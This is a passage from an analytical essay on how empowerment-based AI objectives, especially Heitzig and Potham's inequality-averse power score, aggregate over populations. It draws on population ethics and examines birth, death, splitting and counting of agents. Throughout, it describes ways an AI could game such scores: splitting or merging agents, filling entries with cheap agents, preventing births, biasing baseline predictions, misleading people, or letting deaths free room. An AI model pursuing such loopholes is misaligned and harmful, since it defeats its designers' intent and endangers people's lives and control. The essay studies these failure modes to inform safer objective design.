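The designer's choice of zero point determines which newcomers lower the score. Suppose we keep ξ = 1 and the same inequality aversion, but replace Disempowerment Focus with the requirement that adding a person with no power leaves the score unchanged. Each person then contributes 1 − 2^(−I) to the score instead of −2^(−I). The two versions rank every pair of situations identically when the population is fixed. In the 1,000-unit example, however, the revised score is highest with 500 agents with 1 bit each. If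 the zero point is instead set so that adding a person with 3 bits changes nothing, the score is highest with about 62 agents with 4 bits each. Inequality aversion alone therefore does not stop an AI from creating agents, and may make it create more of them than maximizing the sum would.

Heitzig and Potham's choice of zero has a close parallel in population ethics. Fehige's *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998) argues for what he calls antifrustrationism, the view that creating a desire and satisfying it is, other things being equal, exactly as good as never creating the desire. As Knutsson reports approvingly, Fehige compares a person's life to a barrel of water filled to the rim. Taking out a glass makes the barrel less full, and nothing can make it fuller. Similarly, a person with all her preferences satisfied is morally neutral, and a single frustration makes her existence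 slightly bad. Fehige concludes that "nothing can be better than an empty world".

An all-powerful person in the formula corresponds to someone whose desires are all satisfied in Fehige's view. But the formula counts what someone could achieve across all her possible goals, while Fehige counts only the desires she actually has. Someone perfectly content with only two options adds a penalty of 1/2 under the formula and nothing under Fehige's view. Someone with 40 bits of power whose dearest wish fails adds about a trillionth under the formula, but could be a serious loss for Fehige. A person could therefore accept Heitzig and Potham's axiom about unlimited power without accepting antifrustrationism, or the reverse. Once an AI can change who exists, the axiom commits its designers to ranking an empty world best, a view that designers who want to empower humanity presumably do not hold.

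The same problem arises with time. Heitzig and Potham score the future by adding up penalties over successive moments, giving later ones less weight. Under one of their axioms, adding a final moment in which everyone has unlimited power leaves the score unchanged, so adding a moment with limited power lowers it. Suppose ten people have 6.64 bits of power each in every period, and each period has 99 per cent of the weight of the one before. With the simplest parameters, the long-term score is −3.32 if they live for 1,000 periods and 3.32 if the world ends after one. A designer could prevent this by treating the end of the world as a long period in which everybody is powerless.

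### Splitting and merging agents

All these rules depend on what counts as one agent. Suppose an AI can replace a program that controls 4 bits with two separate programs that control 2 bits each. Together they can still determine which of 16 outcomes occurs, but the scores change.

| Rule | One agent with 4 bits | Two agents with 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4 | 4 |
| Sum of square roots | 2 | 2.83 |
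| Average | 4 | 2 |
| Critical level of 3 bits | 1 | −2 |
| Heitzig and Potham's rule, ξ = 1 | 4 | 1 |

If splitting an agent loses no empowerment, it leaves the plain sum unchanged but raises the sum of square roots. Under the sum of square roots, the AI can keep gaining by splitting agents until each piece controls a single bit. A 64-bit register program scores 8, while 64 one-bit programs together score 64. A rule meant to help the least powerful would then reward the AI for breaking capable agents into weak ones.

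Under the other three rules, the AI raises its score by merging agents. It might do this just by describing a company or a city as one agent, without changing anything in the world. If it treated the ten original people as a single agent with 66.4 bits, their score under Heitzig and Potham's rule would rise from 3.32 to 66.4, although none of them would have gained anything.

Heitzig and Potham avoid this by giving each human a separate term. They mention that a designer could also add a term for the collective power of every possible group. With ten people, there would be 1,023 terms, counting each person as a group of one. If a group's power is the sum of its members' power, including the larger groups raises the penalty only from 0.1 to 0.105 and lowers the score only from 3.32 to 3.26. The AI could no longer raise the score by treating the ten people as one, because each would still have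 a separate term.

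## Rules about who counts and who may be created

An aggregation rule combines the entries of many agents, and its designer must decide which agents have entries. Someone who has died or has never been born controls nothing, so the designer can either leave her out of the formula or enter her with 0 bits. Both options give the same total under a plain sum. Under Heitzig and Potham's inequality-averse rule, where a person with I bits adds a penalty of 2^(−I) if ξ = 1, the choice can determine whether the AI favours a birth or a death.

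### How absent people enter the formula

Suppose eight people are alive with 3 bits of power each, and eight more could be born. The living people's penalties add up to 1, so the score is 0 if the formula leaves out the possible people. If it counts them as having 0 bits, each adds a penalty of 1, and the score is −log2 9, or −3.17. The table shows how one birth or one death changes the score, assuming the child has 3 bits and nobody else's power changes.

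| Situation | Absent people left out | Absent people entered with 0 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Eight people alive | 0 | −3.17 |
| One more is born | −0.17 | −3.02 |
| One of the eight dies instead | 0.19 | −3.30 |

The middle column follows from the axiom that adding a person with unlimited power leaves the score unchanged. Leaving someone out therefore has the same effect on the score as including her with unlimited power, so a birth counts as a fall from unlimited power to 3 bits and a death counts as a rise to unlimited power. An entry of 0 bits describes a dead person's control much better, but it also gives the AI a reason to bring about births.

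Some theories of welfare use a similar zero. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, describes theories that minimize how far each person falls short of the best life she could have had. Some defenders of these theories treat not existing as zero welfare, so creating someone with a miserable life counts as harming her, which is a reason not to create her. Control, unlike welfare, is never negative, so treating not existing as zero control can only count in favour of creating someone.

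A designer might count the dead as having 0 bits and leave out the unborn. Killing one of the eight would then raise her penalty from 1/8 to 1. But every birth eventually leads to a death, and so to a permanent penalty of 1, which would give the AI more reason to prevent births than if it ignored the dead. The designer could limit this by counting a dead person only for the years she would otherwise have lived. The AI would need an unbiased estimate of those years, because a low estimate would improve its score.

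Adding up each person's power over her whole life doesn't solve the problem by itself. Heitzig and Potham mention this as an alternative to combining people at each moment. Suppose a woman has 3 bits every year, each year counts 1 per cent less than the one before, and the other parameters take their simplest values. Her lifetime score is −2.8 if she lives for 80 years and 3 if she dies after one, because a short life has fewer penalties to add up. If the formula also counts 0 bits for each of the 79 years she loses, the early death scores −5.8 instead.

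### Entering everyone who might exist

If people who don't exist have entries, someone must decide how many such people there are. *How important is population ethics* (Uehiro Centre, 2014) defines a merely possible person as one whose future existence depends on what we do now. Its example is Linda, who would have lived happily if Lucia and Leo had met. Any two people who never meet could have had many such children, and an AI that can write programs has far more possible agents to consider.

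The number of entries then works as a population target. In the 1,000-unit example, suppose the formula has entries for the ten living people and ten possible ones. Under the inequality-averse rule, the AI would fill all twenty, leaving each agent with 5.64 bits instead of 6.64. With thousands of entries, it would stop at 500 agents with 1 bit each. The average changes even more, because averaging over a fixed number of entries just divides the sum by a constant. An AI maximizing that average would create the same 368 agents as one maximizing the sum.

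### A list fixed at the start

The opposite approach is to list everyone alive when the AI starts and count nobody else. If the AI maximizes the sum over the ten original people, an eleventh agent with an equal share takes 1.4 bits from them and adds nothing. The list also protects them from replacement, because any replacements' bits would not count. The AI could still create uncounted agents as servants if those agents gave the listed people more control than they used up.

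Cannell saw that children can only lower the score under this rule. As listed people die, the AI also serves fewer and fewer of the people alive. The last listed person alive would receive all 1,000 units, however many great-grandchildren she had. After her death, every outcome would have the same score, and the AI would have no reason to leave anyone any control.

Copying a person makes it unclear who is on the list. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley imagines a surgeon who divides Anna's brain and puts each half into a replica of her body. The two resulting people, Lefty and Righty, both have her psychology and continue her stream of consciousness. If neither counts as Anna, the list treats the operation as her death, although she seems to keep everything that matters in survival. If both count as Anna, the AI can add people to the total without adding a name to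 the list. Thornley calls the welfare version of this problem Repugnant Fission, in which splitting people with wonderful lives into enough people with lives barely worth living raises total welfare. In the example, an AI that could split the ten people into 368 branches, each with an upkeep of 1 unit, would again reach 531 bits.

The designer could give each of two branches half an entry, so that together they count for no more than one person with their average control. Thornley argues against half weights for welfare. Suppose Anna's life would be worth 80 if she were never divided. If a surgeon divides her after a period worth 10, the two branches, Lefty and Righty, can each have 60. With half weights, the total is 10 + 30 + 30 = 70, so division would be worse for her. But if only Lefty survived, with 90, Anna would have 100 in all. Adding a Righty with 10 could hardly harm her, and 60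 each is better than 90 and 10, so division seems better for her than staying undivided. This is a good objection to half weights as an account of Anna's interests, but it has less force if the designer uses them only to stop an AI from creating extra entries.

### A list that changes over time

Under another rule, the AI counts whoever exists at the moment of decision. Children join the list at birth, so the list does not run out as long as people keep having children. Greaves calls the corresponding ethical view presentism and finds few, if any, serious defenders of it. Its most obvious defect is that it ignores future people. If an action now determines whether the next century's people will have wonderful or terrible lives, the two outcomes are equally good under presentism.

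The AI's aim also changes whenever the list does. Suppose it creates 358 programs to assist the ten people, the only ones counted so far. The next day the programs count too. An AI maximizing the sum would now divide the 1,000 units equally, leaving the ten people with 1.44 bits each. An AI that looked ahead would see that the people on today's list would have more empowerment if no names could be added tomorrow. It would therefore have a reason to commit itself to the old list, which would turn a current list into a fixed one. If it could not do that, it would have a reason to prevent births today, because the children would compete with the people it now serves.

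Outsiders can exploit a list that is updated as new agents appear more easily than a fixed one. Anyone who starts a billion simple programs adds a billion agents that the AI must try to empower.

### People who would exist whatever the AI does

A designer might try to include future generations by counting everyone whose existence does not depend on the AI's choice. The ethical version of this rule is necessitarianism, and Greaves objects that its ranking of two options can depend on whether a third is available. Suppose a woman is expecting a child. In option A she will have 5 bits and the child 8, and in option B she will have 6 and the child 1. If these are the only options, both people count and A has the higher total, 13 bits to 7. Now add option C, in which the AI prevents the birth and the woman has 5 bits. The child no longer exists in every option, so only the woman counts, and the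 AI chooses B, which leaves the child with 7 fewer bits than A.

One rule would count only people who will exist whatever the AI does. A powerful AI could prevent almost any birth, so this rule would exclude almost all future children. The AI could also kill anyone now alive, so if "exist" means being alive afterwards, the rule would exclude everyone. Population axiology avoids the second result because, as Greaves explains, it compares whole histories, in which a person who dies early has still lived. Counting this way would include everyone already born. It would still exclude more future people as the AI became able to prevent more births, so the rule would protect them least from the most capable systems.

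### People who would exist if the AI did nothing

The AI would have less influence over who counts if the counted set came from a single prediction of what would happen without it, used for every outcome. Some AI safety proposals penalize a system for departing from such a baseline. This rule would include children whom people would have had anyway and exclude agents that only the AI would create. Preventing an expected birth would then count as a loss, as long as the formula assigned the missing child 0 bits.

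However, almost anything the AI does will change which children are born. If it reroutes a train, Lucia and Leo may meet other people and have different children. The list would still contain Linda, who has no control because she was never born, and would omit the children who do exist. Thornley describes "wide" views in ethics, which handle such cases by first matching each person who exists in both outcomes with herself and then pairing the remaining people across the outcomes. If the prediction contains twelve children and the AI's plan leads to fifteen, twelve would count and three would not.

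The AI could raise its score by choosing which agents to pair as counterparts. For example, it could pair a missing child with a 64-bit register program, which would score highly. The designer would therefore have to require that counterparts be of the same kind. Even then, the AI could favour the children who are easiest to empower.

"Doing nothing" is also hard to define once people rely on the AI. If the AI runs a hospital, switching it off might kill the patients, who would then be missing from the list. If the designer instead recalculates the prediction every day from the current situation, any agents the AI created yesterday would count, because they would exist today even if it did nothing further. The rule would then have the same problem with newcomers as a current list. A prediction fixed at the start avoids this, but after some decades nobody could check it against events. Heitzig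 and Potham warn of a related fault, in which training produces a convenient but inaccurate model of the world and the AI engages in "wishful thinking". A prediction that determines who counts would be particularly vulnerable to this fault.

### A ban on creating agents

A designer could keep the score unchanged and forbid the AI to create agents. The ban would need a definition of an agent, which raises all the difficulties of formal tests of agency. If the score counted every program that controls something, but the ban covered only conscious minds, the AI could still create register programs and raise its score by doing so. If both used the same definition, the AI could not create anything whose existence would raise its score.

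A ban on creating agents would interfere with ordinary work if it defined "agent" broadly. An AI may hand part of a task to a subprogram that plans and acts by itself, or run a game whose characters pursue goals. It may even need simulated people to calculate its score, because Heitzig and Potham's AI has to predict what a person would do for each goal she might have. If it used detailed simulations, a person with 1,000 possible goals could require 1,000 simulated people, and a strict ban would forbid the calculation. The designer could allow temporary agents as long as the score never counts them. This would remove the incentive to multiply them, but if any of them had minds, the score would give the AI no reason to protect them.

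The AI could also create agents indirectly. It might publish the programs' code, pay a company to run them, or build a device that becomes an agent only after months of learning. Extending the ban to everything that makes new agents more likely would cover these methods, but it would also forbid fertility treatment and perhaps affordable housing. A ban on creating agents also would not stop the AI from removing them, which several aggregation rules reward.

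### Leaving births to people

An exception for births that people choose would let the AI help couples who want children, but the AI would still affect their choices. For example, an AI that managed housing could make large flats cheap and small ones scarce. If this raised the average from 1.6 to 2.4 children per couple, the next generation would be 50% larger than it would otherwise have been, even though every couple had decided for itself.

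Persuasion could work similarly. Heitzig and Potham expect that their AI might sometimes give people false beliefs about how others will behave, when accurate ones would lead to worse coordination and less power. A couple's decision to have a child may depend on whether their friends will have children or the local school will stay open, so an AI could raise the birth rate by misleading people about each other's plans. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for the gap between people's beliefs about each other and the AI's own predictions. This would discourage such lies, but the AI could still choose which truths people hear.

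The AI would have less reason to interfere if births had no effect on its score, so a designer might correct the score after each birth to cancel the change. Greaves reports an argument by John Broome that the corresponding principle in ethics is close to self-contradictory. If adding a child with welfare 5 is exactly as good as adding nobody, and so is adding the same child with welfare 100, then the two additions must be equally good, which they plainly are not. Similarly, an AI with a full correction would have no preference, before conception, about whether a child would have 3 bits or 10. Subtracting a fixed amount for each birth, equal to the value of a person with 3 bits, would give it a preference, but its score would then rise with each child above 3 bits and fall with each child below, which makes 3 bits a critical level again.

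Leaving births to people also leaves the decision to those who already exist. Eckersley mentions the concern that AI systems may build in a "dictatorship of the present" if they learn by pooling existing people's preferences. Letting existing people decide seems acceptable when parents are considering one child, but it is more troubling if the owners of a data centre are considering a billion digital minds.

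### Softer maximization

Other safeguards change how hard the AI pursues its score. In Heitzig and Potham's soft maximization, the AI picks actions at random but makes better-scoring ones more likely. If two actions differ by d bits of score, the odds in favour of the better one are

2^(β · d) to 1

where β sets how strongly the AI maximizes. In their 2025 experiment with the locked door, Heitzig and Potham raised β from 1 to 5 during training. A low β risks actions that disempower people by the AI's own measure. A high β risks actions that only seem to empower them because the measure or the AI's model is wrong.

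When the inequality-averse score leaves out absent people, a birth in a population of eight lowers it by 0.17 bits. At β = 5, an AI choosing between allowing and preventing the birth would prevent it 64 per cent of the time. The same β would hardly restrain an AI that maximized a sum, because going from ten agents to eleven raises the sum by 5.1 bits, which makes the odds in favour of creating the eleventh more than 50 million to one. Heitzig and Potham's score varies much less because they take the logarithm of the combined penalties. Soft maximization therefore needs a β suited to the scale of the score, which for a sum over agents grows with the population.

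The number of available actions matters too. If one action prevents a birth and 1,000 others each lead to a different child, each of the 1,000 is less likely than prevention, but their combined probability is 99.8 per cent. Repeated decisions have a similar effect. An AI with a 1 per cent chance each day of doing something irreversible has a 97 per cent chance of doing it within a year.

Entering possible people with 0 bits can leave a soft maximizer with almost no preference for keeping living people alive. With a million such entries, the deaths of all eight living people would lower the score by only about 0.00001 bits. At β = 5, the AI would be almost as likely to choose their deaths as their survival. A strict maximizer would always choose survival, because survival still scores higher.

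### Requiring only that power not fall

Heitzig and Potham also describe an AI that uses long-term aggregate power as a constraint on some other task. In one version, the AI may take an action only if the expected long-term score is at least what it would be if aggregate power stayed at its present level. Among the permitted actions, it chooses the one that best helps its user. It gains nothing by raising the score further, so it has no general incentive to create more agents.

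With ξ = 1, if a population of equals doubles, each person needs one more bit to keep aggregate power constant. In the example, twenty people would each need 7.64 bits instead of 6.64. This takes 200 units each instead of 100, or 4,000 units in all instead of 1,000. Doubling the population therefore takes four times the resources, and a population that grows by 1 per cent a year needs resources to grow by about 2 per cent a year.

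This is a strong barrier to crowds of weak agents. The ten people's penalties add up to 0.1, while one newcomer with 1 bit adds 0.5, so no increase in the ten people's power could offset the newcomer's penalty. But the constraint can also conflict with births that people choose. If the population grows faster than the AI can empower it, every permissible action may involve preventing births, or there may be no permissible action. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a requirement of this kind can be impossible to satisfy. A natural disaster could also make it impossible, so the designer would need to specify what the AI does when no action is permissible.

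The constraint also permits some killings if the dead drop out of the formula. When one of the eight people with 3 bits each dies, the score rises by 0.19 bits. The AI could then take 0.19 bits from each of the seven survivors without the score falling below its original level.

### Which rules cover each other's gaps

The table compares the rules. Its entries for the lists describe an AI that maximizes the sum of empowerment over those who count. Its entries for all possible agents and the no-decrease constraint describe an AI that follows the inequality-averse rule.

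| Rule | Incentive to create agents | Incentive to prevent or remove them | A way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Only as servants | Newcomers use resources | Split listed people |
| Current list | Only as servants, until they join | Future members will compete | Freeze the list |
| Unavoidable people | Only as servants | Newcomers use resources | Become able to prevent their births |
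| No-action list | Replacements for missing people | Extra agents use resources | Bias the prediction or the pairing |
| All possible agents | Strong, up to the number of entries | None while entries and resources remain | Fill entries with the cheapest agents |
| Ban on creation | Remains, but the AI may not act on it | Unchanged | Get others to create them |
| Births left to people | Unchanged | Unchanged | Change prices, persuade |
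| Soft maximization | Weaker if scores differ little | Weaker if scores differ little | Many actions, repeated chances |
| No-decrease constraint | Only to satisfy the constraint | Newcomers may break it | Remove weak people |

A list and a ban work well together. With the list, the AI has little to gain from new agents and therefore little reason to search for loopholes in the ban. The ban stops it from creating uncounted servants. Children need an exception to the ban and a place on the list at birth. This again gives the AI a reason to prevent births, but a no-decrease constraint weakens that reason because the AI no longer seeks every available bit of empowerment for the people already listed.

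The constraint also needs to count the dead as having 0 bits of empowerment, at least for the years they would otherwise have lived, so that removing someone cannot create room to disempower the rest. It should compare the same people before and after each action. If a couple has a child, she would then be counted both before and after each later action, and the AI would not have to make everyone else more powerful to offset her arrival. It would still have to offset any control the others lost by sharing resources with her.

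This combination leaves the next generation poorly protected before it is born, because a person's future control doesn't count until she exists. A no-action list could protect children whom people would have had anyway, but it relies on a prediction that the AI might bias. None of the combinations stops the AI from influencing how many children people choose to have, since an AI that affects housing, work or conversation also affects births, even when it has no aim concerning them.
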